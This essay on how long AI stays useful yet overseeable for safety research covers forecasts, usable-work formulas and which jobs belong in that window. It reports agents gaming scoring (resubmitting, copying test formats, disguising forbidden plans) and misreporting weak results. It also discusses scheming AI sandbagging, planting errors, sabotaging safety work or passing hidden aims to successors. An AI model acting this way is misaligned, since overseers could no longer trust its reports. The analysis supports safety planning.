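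OpenAI's results are also much less dramatic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out* (2026) reports that, on a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress. Part of the difference may come from which models are counted. The blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could still fit a single jump followed by the old rate, but that including its internal models rules this out. There may also be a real difference between the companies.

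METR's report is not a reason to halve the four-month doubling time. The acceleration it describes began around October 2025, and some of the models behind the four-month figure came out after that, so halving the figure would count part of the speed-up twice.

Whether progress will go on accelerating matters more for the window. Suppose that software efficiency doubles *r* times whenever the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research it does. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. If *r* is 1, the pace is steady. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.8 times as long. With a first doubling of four months, and with task length doubling whenever efficiency does, the four doublings in the example take about 12 months instead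 of 16. If *r* is below 1, improvements get harder to find faster than AI can add research effort, and progress slows down.

The usual objection is that researchers need chips for experiments, and better software doesn't supply them. Doubling AI's efficiency might then produce only about 1.4 times as much research. With *r* still at 1.5, each doubling now takes about 1.12 times as long as the last, and the same four doublings take 19 months. A modest change in how much research depends on chips can turn acceleration into slowdown. However, developers also keep buying chips, which speeds progress up.

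METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no sign that a limit on chips, data or algorithms would stop progress in the next twelve months. It said that it wasn't confident and that its understanding had changed several times as more information came in. *METR Time Horizons* nevertheless predicts that the fast trend will end in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been quickly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and can't keep doing so at the same rate once it makes up a large share of their computing budget. The past few years of progress also depended on huge increases in money and chips, which may not continue.

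There is good reason to think that AI is speeding up research at at least one company, but much weaker reason to think that this speedup can sustain itself. A self-sustaining speedup would shorten the window most.

### How much time a lead can buy

No leading company shows much sign of having a longer lead than the one to twelve months that Greenblatt and Larsen assume. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon METR had measured, at about five hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then had a longer one, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one longer still. All three models came out within about two and a half months.

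Lead time is the gap in capability divided by the rival's rate of progress. Claude Opus 4.6 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, a gap of about one doubling. A rival that doubles its horizon every seven months would close that gap in seven months, and one that doubles every four months would close it in four. Faster progress across the industry therefore shortens the window in two ways, because AI becomes too capable to oversee sooner and the same technical lead lasts for less time. If AI speeds up only the leader's research, the lead grows instead.

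Public models are a poor guide to how far a company is ahead of its rivals. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and METR found them better than any model the public had seen. Rivals presumably have unreleased models as well, so a company that plans to use a six-month lead for safety work may have a lead of only two months.

Rivals can also catch up by copying. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that the details might show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Theft would be worse, because a one-year lead could disappear in days if a rival stole the method for training an AI that had automated research, or the model itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think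 that China could probably steal the method, and perhaps the model.

A slowdown can add more time than the leader's head start only if its rivals slow down too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a joint slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI support him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump do not.

### From forecasts to lengths

In November 2026, forecasters moved their expected dates for powerful AI much earlier, mainly because of METR's report. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's previous median for this was about 2030. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

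The group's methods give dates more than a year apart. Its main model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate for November, gives a median of February 2027. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing promising experiments, gives July or September. Extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives the middle of 2028. The group also uses a toy model by Tom Davidson, who studies self-accelerating AI progress. That model predicts superintelligence in around a year, but only if software improvements can sustain the acceleration by themselves.

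Most of these methods agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several start from the same METR estimate. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's main model put the chance of an acceleration this large at less than 4%. The world may have changed a lot since then, or the model may never have been reliable. The group published quickly and warned of possible errors.

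Others who take the risk seriously are more cautious. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives the superhuman researcher a somewhat less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Naam thinks the forecasts rest on benchmarks that exaggerate what AI can do in real work. By contrast, OpenAI board member Paul Christiano, speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls this an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom still think in terms of years.

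The window's length is the interval between two dates, so a forecast of when one kind of AI will arrive isn't enough to determine it. If the superhuman researcher arrived in 2029 and AI able to disempower people came three months later, the window might still be short. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in one year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the year would become about 18 months, or 16 months with a later correction to 75%. The window could open before AI automates all coding and would very likely close before superintelligence, so it isn't quite the same interval.

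The length of the window also depends on what kind of change comes first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes two paths. On the first, AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off a rapid intelligence explosion. On the second, increasingly capable AI transforms the economy first, which gives people far more time to work with useful AI they can still oversee. Forethought thinks planners pay too much attention to the first path, partly because it is easier to picture.

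Because of these uncertainties, a planner needs several estimates of the window's length. The table gives the formula's results for three distances and three rates of progress, leaving out any time gained by slowing. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before.

| Distance between the boundaries | Seven months per doubling | Four months per doubling | Four months at first, then accelerating |
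|---|---|---|---|
| 2 doublings | 14 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 4 doublings | 28 months | 16 months | 12 months |
| 6 doublings | 42 months | 24 months | 15 months |

The length of the window depends on the speed of AI progress and at least as much on the gap in capability between AI that is useful and AI that can no longer be overseen. METR and others have published a lot about the speed, but nobody has measured the gap. Acceleration makes a big difference only if the gap is wide. A lead of one to twelve months could more than double the shortest of these windows but would add little to the longest.

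The evidence doesn't support precise probabilities for the cells. Recent measurements fit the four-month column better than the seven-month one, and METR's findings make the last column a serious possibility. A reasonable planner would therefore give most weight to windows of roughly half a year to two years, and some to longer ones. Anthropic's figures suggest the window may already have opened for some kinds of research. If it has, the time left is shorter by the months since then.

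## How much usable work fits into the window

The amount of usable work depends first on how much AI can produce:

work produced = copies × speed × share given to safety × time

Copies are the AI systems a developer can run at once, and speed is how much one copy gets done compared with a human researcher. The result comes out in researcher-years, each being what one person does in a year. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies at five times human speed and gives 10% of them to safety for half a year:

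10,000 × 5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2,500 researcher-years

A team of 100 people would do 50 researcher-years in the same time.

But work is usable only if someone has checked it. Suppose the 100 people stop doing research and review the AI's work instead, and that checking something takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do it. Their 50 years of labour then cover 500 researcher-years of AI work. If 30% of that is good enough to rely on, 150 researcher-years are usable:

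usable work = share that survives checking × the smaller of (work produced, work people can check)

The developer ends up with 6% of what its AI produced. That is still three times what the 100 people would have done themselves, even if all their own work had been good. The factor of three is the share of checked work that survives (0.3) divided by the effort of checking work relative to doing it (0.1). It doesn't depend on the number of copies as long as people can't check everything. If it fell below one, people would produce more usable work by doing the research themselves.

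The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Work produced | Work checked | Usable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2,500 | 500 | 150 |
| 20% of copies on safety | 5,000 | 500 | 150 |
| 200 reviewers | 2,500 | 1,000 | 300 |
| One year instead of half | 5,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Checking costs a hundredth of doing | 2,500 | 2,500 | 750 |
| Checking costs three tenths of doing | 2,500 | 167 | 50 |

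Doubling the AI labour adds no usable work in the second row because nobody has time to check the extra output. A developer could still use the surplus labour to repeat experiments and pick the best results for people to review. If that raised the survival rate from 30% to 60%, usable work would double to 300 researcher-years. But the AI might pick the results that look best to reviewers, and some of those could be wrong in ways that reviewers miss.

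### How much people can check

Checking has already become a limit in commercial software. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer decided in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that a colleague normally reviews before it is added. The company reached its target after ten months, according to records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

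Each reviewer therefore faced about twice as many pull requests, but the median reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without a comment. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Close human review grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers, which supports using a fixed limit on checking in the formula.

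The code did not get visibly worse. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, although He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and incidents. This result is less reassuring for safety research, because a faulty program often causes trouble soon after someone runs it, whereas a mistaken conclusion that an AI is safe may cause no trouble until the AI is much more capable.

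People also have to help while AI is working. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that, by OpenAI's own figures, people had stepped in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. This help comes out of the same hours as checking. If each researcher-year of AI work in the example took a twentieth of a year of help as well as a tenth of a year of checking, the 100 people could cover only 333 researcher-years, of which 100 would be usable.

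AI could take over part of the checking. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the criticisms that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. But criticisms from different AI reviewers overlapped 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would.

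The AI conference AAAI also tried AI reviews. In the survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9% of respondents found them useful, but 49.4% thought the AI had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. AI reviewers can make a human check quicker, and that alone could matter a lot in the formula. But agreement among ten copies of one model is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people.

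### Research that a computer can score

Some alignment research needs little human checking because a computer can score the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small language models. The faults included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method and train a model with it for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests, and all the agents could see the result and build on it.

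The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share achieved = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that did nothing for one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. The scoring program also rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

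For all ten faults, the leading method improved the model's result on a further test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average, and cost about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher. The comparison unfairly favours the agents, because people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. In a fairer test of human guidance, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

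The plan for the window, however, needs AI to align a system more capable than itself. In a small trial of this, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The result is impressive for so little work, but Sonnet had been optimizing for that same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

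Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those 39, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents copied the format of the tests in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying very hard to escape detection.

For research like this, checking may take even less than a hundredth of the effort of doing the work, the ratio in one of the table's cases. Once the tests exist, another attempt takes almost no human time. But people still have to choose and validate the tests, and they can't write one for a fault that nobody has noticed.

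### Open-ended research

Agents have done much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would answer a question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about how to detect that a model is receiving data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, with $3,000 for AI use and additional money for chips. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results 2 and 1 on the conference's scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

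The agents managed all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem without help. Their literature reviews also impressed the authors. But their judgement was poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the negative results as substantial findings.

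An AI reviewer rejected every draft, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They spent less than half of their budget for AI use. More copies or more money would probably not have helped much. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. If 30% of such projects succeeded, two out of two would fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But neither paper came close to acceptance. Stronger models have come out since, so the result is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it will go wrong in the window.

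The AI reviewer found many of the same faults as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't determine whether the reviewer could tell good papers from bad or would have rejected any paper. If it could, AI might already be able to recognise good research before it can produce it, and checking would then take much less effort.

### Errors that pass review

A developer can see how much AI work passes review, but some of the work that passes will be wrong. If reviewers accept 40% of the AI's work and a quarter of what they accept is wrong, only 30% is usable. The developer also doesn't know which of the accepted work is wrong.

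*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives several reasons why such errors may be harder to find in AI research than in human research. Training AI on people's approval removes only the mistakes they notice. AI may also make mistakes that a person would never think to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. And if AI produces a lot of research quickly, reviewers will feel pressure to hurry.

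The same mistake may also run through many studies. If one model wrote ten papers, each concluding that the next AI is not scheming, and each had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about six in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and would be wrong without it, that chance is at least 10%. Counting papers or researcher-years would therefore greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

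One of the paper's suggestions is to have AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies from which people could predict the main conclusions of the original research. People would then have less to check and fewer hidden connections to worry about. This would help most if reviewers could confirm that the new studies left out nothing important, which is itself difficult.

### Carlsmith's answers to poor evaluation

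In his essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith treats evaluation as a serious difficulty but offers several ways to reduce it. Besides experimental and conceptual work, he describes a kind that is easier to evaluate, because people only need to check whether a number went up. Much of the research on making AI more capable is of this kind, as is the work of Chen and colleagues. A lot of alignment research is experimental, but overall safety assessments are partly conceptual, like philosophy, where people have a much poorer record of reaching agreement.

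His main answer is that people can evaluate the process that produced a piece of research as well as the research itself. Suppose they can judge answers to easy and medium physics problems but not hard ones. They can train an AI on the easy problems and test it on the medium ones. If it does well, they have some reason to expect it to do well on the hard ones too, provided it isn't manipulating the evidence. Tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning could also show whether it was trying to do the task properly.

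AI can also help people judge the research, which is called scalable oversight. It might break a question into smaller parts, or argue one side of it against another AI. Carlsmith suggests ways to test how well this works. Researchers could withhold recent string theory results from an AI's training, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people who had missed the mistakes could find them with AI's help.

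Experiments like these would help a planner because they measure the two least reliable numbers in the estimate, the effort needed for checking and the share of accepted work that is right. Carlsmith admits that the methods may have limited reach. A large team of untrained people probably couldn't judge new work in string theory even with a lot of help, and experts might also be unable to judge research far beyond their own level. However, the first goal is only to judge research at the level of the best human experts, which should be much easier.

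He also lists more mundane obstacles. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few experts to give feedback, and getting AI to do any job well takes a lot of effort specific to that job. These problems could use up months of the window before work reaches the speed assumed in the estimate.

### Deliberate underperformance

A scheming AI could reduce usable work by withholding its best research, often called sandbagging, or by planting errors. Sandbagging lowers the speed and quality of what the AI produces. Planted errors lower the share that people can rely on, and checking takes more effort because reviewers have to look for them. In the table, when checking takes three tenths as much effort as doing the work, only 50 researcher-years are usable, which is no more than the 100 reviewers would have produced without the AI.

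Scheming also weakens Carlsmith's hope that companies' efforts to evaluate AI work in other sciences will help alignment too. A schemer might do excellent biology and poor alignment research, so good work in one field would be weaker evidence of good work in the other.

Carlsmith sees three ways to deal with this. The AI that developers want to use may not scheme, developers may be able to detect and prevent scheming, or they may get good and safe research even from an AI that schemes. He finds the last option quite frightening, and it would require especially good methods for judging finished work.

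Getting usable work from a scheming AI is most plausible for tasks that a computer can score, since developers can train the AI directly on the score and notice if it performs poorly for a model of its ability. For conceptual research, they would have to rely on human judgement, which is weakest there. A planner who thinks scheming is likely should therefore count very little conceptual work as usable, even if the AI produces a lot of it.

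### Chips for experiments

The copies in the estimate need chips to run on, and their experiments need more. Experiments took little chip time in the kind of research Chen and colleagues studied. Testing about 150 methods, with half an hour of training each, takes 75 hours on one chip. But a single experiment that trains a model on that chip for a week takes 168 hours, and some questions may need many such runs.

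Carlsmith thinks alignment experiments often need much less computing power than experiments on making AI more capable. One worrying exception he gives would be if ordinary pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, turned out to produce schemers. Researchers might then have to compare different kinds of pre-training, and the computing power needed would rise very quickly.

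Redwood Research expects extra AI labour, relative to extra chips, to help the safety work needed around handoff more than it helps capabilities research. If so, a shortage of chips would hold back work on successor models more than it held back safety work. This advantage depends on which safety questions remain open by then. For example, a developer that needed to study dangerous behaviour in its largest models couldn't substitute thousands of AI copies studying small ones.

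### Steps that cannot be hurried

Some research takes time however many copies and chips a developer has. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains from faster processing, gives the effect:

overall speed-up = 1 / (*u* + (1 − *u*) / *s*)

Here *u* is the share of the original time that nobody can shorten, and *s* is the speed-up of everything else. If *u* is a fifth, the overall speed-up cannot exceed five, even if all the other steps take no time. Half a year then yields at most 2.5 years of sequential progress (each step builds on the one before).

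With the fivefold speed of the example, the overall speed-up is only about 2.8, so half a year yields 1.4 years of progress at the normal pace. Redwood Research suggests that AIs about as capable as the best human experts might run more than thirty times as fast as people, but even at thirty times, half a year yields only about 2.2 years. The 2,500 researcher-years in the example are therefore more like a year or two of work in an enormous field than centuries of scientific history.

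Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2022 that adding researchers doesn't speed up some alignment work much. Some research can be divided among many people, but other research needs a line of thought to develop over years, because researchers can't see the next question until they have understood the last one. In his view, work that brings powerful AI nearer uses up time that a larger safety field can't replace, even if that work also helps safety somewhat.

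The usual reply is that AI can shorten the steps themselves. A copy running thirty times as fast as a person could do a month's thinking in a day, then pass everything it had learned to other copies. This is a good answer for steps that consist of thinking, and it makes the history of human research a poor guide to how long those steps must take. But the long lines of thought Soares has in mind are largely conceptual, and today's AI is comparatively bad at conceptual work, so thinking faster won't help much if it keeps choosing the wrong questions.

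The reply is also weaker for experiments that must run for a long time. Chen and colleagues worry that the more serious faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Alignment would then keep improving but fall behind capabilities, where feedback comes sooner. They suggest training AI to predict which experiments will succeed, so that researchers can skip many of the others. Good predictions would shorten the sequence, but researchers would still need to run the experiments that a safety decision depended on.

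Human review can add delays that nobody can shorten if AI must wait for people's approval before every new step. AI could carry on while people check earlier results, but then a mistake may spoil everything built on it. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, all ten steps in a chain are right only about 35% of the time. It therefore makes sense for people to check the results that much later work will depend on, even if this delays the research.

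### The share given to safety

A developer's decision about how much AI labour to give to safety matters most for work that takes little effort to check. In the original example, the developer could cut safety's share from 10% to 2% before losing any usable work. If checking took only a hundredth as much effort as doing the work, cutting the share from 10% to 5% would halve the usable work.

In 2023, OpenAI pledged its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", as quoted in Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024). This was a fixed amount, so even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the team's share would have shrunk as the company added computing power. If a company doubled its computing power every year, a fifth of its original stock would be 1.25% of the total after four years.

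A more useful promise would be to report, every few months, the share of all computing power that safety research actually uses. It would also have to define safety research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways but also makes it a better product, so a company could reach an impressive percentage by counting work it would have done anyway.

Safety research also needs more than computing power. In the original example, another hundred competent reviewers would double the amount of usable work, but another thousand copies working on safety would add none. Such reviewers are scarce and take time to train, so a developer that starts looking for them only when the window opens may find few available.

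## Which jobs have to be finished inside the window

People can check only part of what AI produces, so every job that a developer takes on in the window uses reviewers' time that another job could have had. Three questions help to decide which jobs people must finish before it closes:

- Does the job need AI labour? If people can do it by themselves, they can do it before the window opens.
- Does a later decision depend on it? If none does, the job can wait for better AI.
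- Would missing it be hard to reverse? If people could put things right afterwards, the job can give way to one where they couldn't.

A job belongs in the window if all three answers are yes. Importance alone isn't enough. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would probably do more good than a test that shows whether one new model is scheming. But the cure would still work if it came two years late, whereas the test is of little use once the developer has let the model help build its successor.

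A job can also end up in the window because nobody did it earlier. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* recommends that a careful company spend most of its safety resources on preparation until AI speeds up AI research about threefold. The company would mainly raise awareness of the risks, get ready to elicit safety research from AI, and prepare extreme security. If it puts these off, it will have to do them later with people it needs for other work. Jobs can also be started too soon. Carlsmith worries that people will waste precious time getting work out of AI that a slightly more capable model would have done far more efficiently.

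### The case for leaving a question until later

In *Which questions can't we punt?*, the research group Forethought argues for putting off strategy research, the study of what people should do about AI, where it can wait. Forethought reasons that researchers have more open questions than time, and that AI, together with growing human interest, will at some point provide far more capacity for this research. It adds that work done today could then be worth only a tiny fraction of what it seems worth now, unless it is useful before that point or makes the AI's help arrive sooner or work better. Forethought concludes that researchers should concentrate on decisions that people will have to take before the help arrives.

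As a marker, Forethought suggests the point when strategic research capacity reaches 100 times today's, plus a month or two for the new capacity to produce results. It roughly guesses that this will happen in five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. At that capacity, a year of today's research would take less than four days. Someone who spends this year on a question that doesn't need an answer for a decade may therefore save later researchers only a few days.

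That calculation assumes that extra capacity can replace an early start, and Forethought makes exceptions for work where that may not be true. Some questions may need a long sequence of thought, such as how beings of vastly different size and intelligence could live together well. Nobody has to answer this soon, but an answer may require new theory and many years. Basic concepts may also deserve work now, because AI might learn to do research within existing concepts before it can devise better ones. During that period, clearer concepts from people would make the AI's research more useful. Forethought also recommends a quick first attempt at many of the questions that people postpone, in case some of them can't wait.

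A reader objected in the comments that the expected help may not come in time. The company with the best AI might do no research of this kind. AI might become good at engineering long before it is good at philosophy. People might also need an answer earlier than they thought, because new ideas take time to spread. Suppose there is a chance *p* that AI will do 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer. Work done today then keeps about this share of its apparent value:

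share kept = (1 − *p*) + *p*/100

At a *p* of 50%, the work keeps about half its value, and at 90% it keeps about 11%. The reader doubted that anyone could be more than 90% sure for many questions. Since one topic is often worth more than twice as much as another, halving its value often wouldn't change the choice between them. The reader also calculated that if the value of extra work falls in proportion to the work already done, people should do half as much on a topic with a 50% chance of later help as on an equally important topic with none, which is much more than a low-effort first attempt.

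In a reply, Forethought's side accepted the arithmetic but argued for higher values of *p* for some questions. For example, people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that there would be much more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon. This argument is fair for remote questions, such as who should own distant galaxies, but much weaker for questions that could come up within a year or two, because a small error about timing would make the help arrive too late.

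Later help from AI has to be trustworthy as well as arrive in time. Suppose there is a 90% chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time, but only a 60% chance that people can then rely on it. The chance of usable help is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, and work done in the window keeps about 47% of its value, compared with 11% if people were certain to be able to rely on the AI. This affects alignment most, because people can't leave the job of making an AI trustworthy to that same AI. They would have no good reason to accept its answer.

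### Nine candidates

In the table's AI labour column, "partly" means people can do a large part of the job before the window opens.

| Job | Needs AI labour? | A later decision depends on it? | Hard to reverse if missed? | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning the next generation of AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | A misaligned generation would help to build the one after it. |
| Measuring risk | Partly | Yes | Yes | Without an estimate of the danger, a developer can't sensibly decide whether to train a model, release it or hand off to it. |
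| Securing model weights | Partly | Yes | Yes | Nobody can take back a stolen model, and a thief could wipe out the developer's lead. |
| Verification technology and other ways of buying time | Partly | Yes | Yes | Rivals are unlikely to slow down together unless each can check on the other, and lost months don't come back. |
| Forecasting and decision support | Yes | Yes | Partly | Leaders will take some of their largest decisions about AI inside the window, though they can correct some bad ones. |
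| Defences against engineered pathogens | Partly | Perhaps | Yes | Nobody can undo a pandemic, but AI may not make one much likelier until after the window closes. |
| Human enhancement and brain emulation | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | If only smarter people can solve alignment, everything depends on this job, and otherwise it can wait. |
| General science and medicine | Partly | No | For patients | Later AI can probably find the same cures faster, but people will die in the meantime. |
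| Long-run questions such as space governance | No | No | Rarely | Nobody has to decide inside the window how to divide the galaxies. |

Aligning the next generation of models deserves priority in the window. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a roadmap in which Greenblatt and Larsen rank what a misaligned AI might do before handoff. Their greatest concern is that it would plant hidden aims in later models. Developers will probably use AI to design the algorithms and write much of the training data for each new model, so one misaligned generation could pass its aims on to the rest. Greenblatt and Larsen rank sabotage of safety research second and AI gaining political influence third, for instance over the company that runs it. They worry less about an AI escaping, because most of the chips it would want are inside the company.

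This job is narrower than aligning superintelligence. Forethought would postpone much of the work on superintelligence, especially work on scenarios where it arrives in a world otherwise like today's. It would continue research on misalignment in earlier systems and on building AI that people can trust with the next, harder problems. This division makes sense if each generation of AI can help align the next. If methods that work on one generation suddenly fail on the next, there will be little time left for the postponed research. A planner who thinks such a failure is likely should do some of that research early.

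Measuring risk takes up more of the window than it sounds. Greenblatt and Larsen think that building good tests could be most of the difficulty in their main lines of safety research, because the tests have to resemble the systems and tasks that developers actually use. People can build early versions now, but they can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. They can, however, have tools for making tests ready, along with staff who know how to use them, so that developers learn more about the AI they are relying on sooner.

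Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Greenblatt and Larsen treat them as the most important thing to secure. They also warn that outsiders might tamper with a model to give it a secret loyalty, which would be disastrous if people later let it make decisions for them. AI can help build the defences, but a scheming AI could leave itself a way through them. Greenblatt and Larsen therefore want either good control over the AI doing this work or an AI too weak to scheme. Both conditions are easier to meet early, which is a reason to do as much of the work as possible before the window opens.

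Buying time covers anything that makes governments and rivals more willing to delay, reduces what they lose by delaying, or lengthens the leader's own lead. Greenblatt and Larsen include chips with built-in mechanisms for enforcing an agreement, searches for secret AI projects, and AI inspectors. An inspector could examine everything in a rival's data centre and report only whether the rival had kept the agreement, so neither side would have to reveal its methods. This work needs comparatively little human checking, because it can be tested by having one team try to hide a training run while another tries to find it. Their list also includes weapons research, which is much more dangerous because a misaligned AI might take control of the weapons.

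A company acting alone might gain only a few extra months, but an agreement between governments could gain much more. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the group recommends but doesn't predict, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay on what success in AI safety would involve, had a more modest goal of AI that people could trust at least as much as well-regarded humans, followed by more than three years before competition forced anyone to build much stronger systems. Either delay would make room for jobs that a short window excludes, so work on securing a delay can add many times more time than it takes. But that work gains nothing if governments don't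 want to slow down, however good the technology is.

Better forecasts and advice help with all these decisions, but only if they arrive before people decide. People can score forecasts, but they have no similar way to check advice on a decision nobody has faced before. Greenblatt and Larsen would put effort into AI that reasons well about philosophy and strategy, because safety research and handoff both require it, but they note that training such AI is capabilities research and might make the successors arrive sooner. Forecasting tools therefore seem a better use of the early months than general advisers.

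Defending against engineered pathogens requires thinking, which AI can speed up, and physical preparation, which takes time anyway. Forethought isn't sure whether AI will cause severe biological risks before its marker, or whether people need to begin some defences by then even if the risks come later. A reader of its argument pointed out that strategy research is almost pure thought, and that disease monitoring is a better example of work with unavoidable delays. Even if an AI designs a good network of laboratories to test for new viruses, people can't build it in a week. They should start on such networks early, mostly without AI, and can leave more of the design of new drugs and vaccines until later.

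### What waiting costs

If work on medicine is postponed, some people will die before a cure arrives. The question here is only whether that work should use time that people would otherwise spend on safety. Carlsmith uses the term "backdrop capacity" for a civilisation's general health, wealth, wisdom and quality of institutions. He thinks improving it could help a lot if there is time for AI to change the economy before superintelligence. But he doubts that safety efforts should focus on this, because the effect on the risk of losing control is so diffuse. Companies also have commercial reasons to use AI for medicine, so the work would go on even if everyone concerned with safety left it alone. The harm from their postponing it is therefore real, but much smaller than the total value of new cures.

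Brain emulation means having a working copy of a person's brain on a computer. It might produce researchers who could keep up with AI, as might biological ways of making people smarter. Carlsmith lists ways AI could help develop it, such as mapping the connections between nerve cells and improving brain scanners. Most of this can wait if ordinary people and AI can solve alignment together. If they can't, waiting could be fatal, because the technology would take years even with a huge amount of AI labour. Greenblatt, who has very low confidence in his estimates here, doesn't know how to decide whether emulation is promising enough for a massive effort. Working that out would be a much smaller task, and he counts it as an important part of the earlier work.

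Postponing most long-run questions does little harm. Forethought expects people to deal with space governance only after AI can give them much better strategic advice. A planner might still want basic concepts and a rough idea of when the issue will arise, in case somebody tries to make a binding deal early. The welfare of AI systems, which matters if some of them can suffer, is a harder case. Forethought would postpone detailed questions about how to deploy AI systems in ways that are good for the systems themselves, but would look now for early choices that are hard to undo. One reader would do more now, because bad norms for treating AI could become entrenched before anyone had studied the alternatives.

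The sources disagree about whether to work out deals with AI inside the window, such as offering an AI something it wants in exchange for honest work. Forethought expects no such deal to matter for safety in the early period and would leave the details for later. Greenblatt and Larsen include deals among the ways to get useful work from a misaligned model, so on their view the subject belongs in the window. They differ over when AI will be able to keep a bargain and have reason to want one.

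### Where the published lists differ

Carlsmith regards automated alignment research as the most important use of AI for safety. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends a broader set of AI tools, in three clusters:

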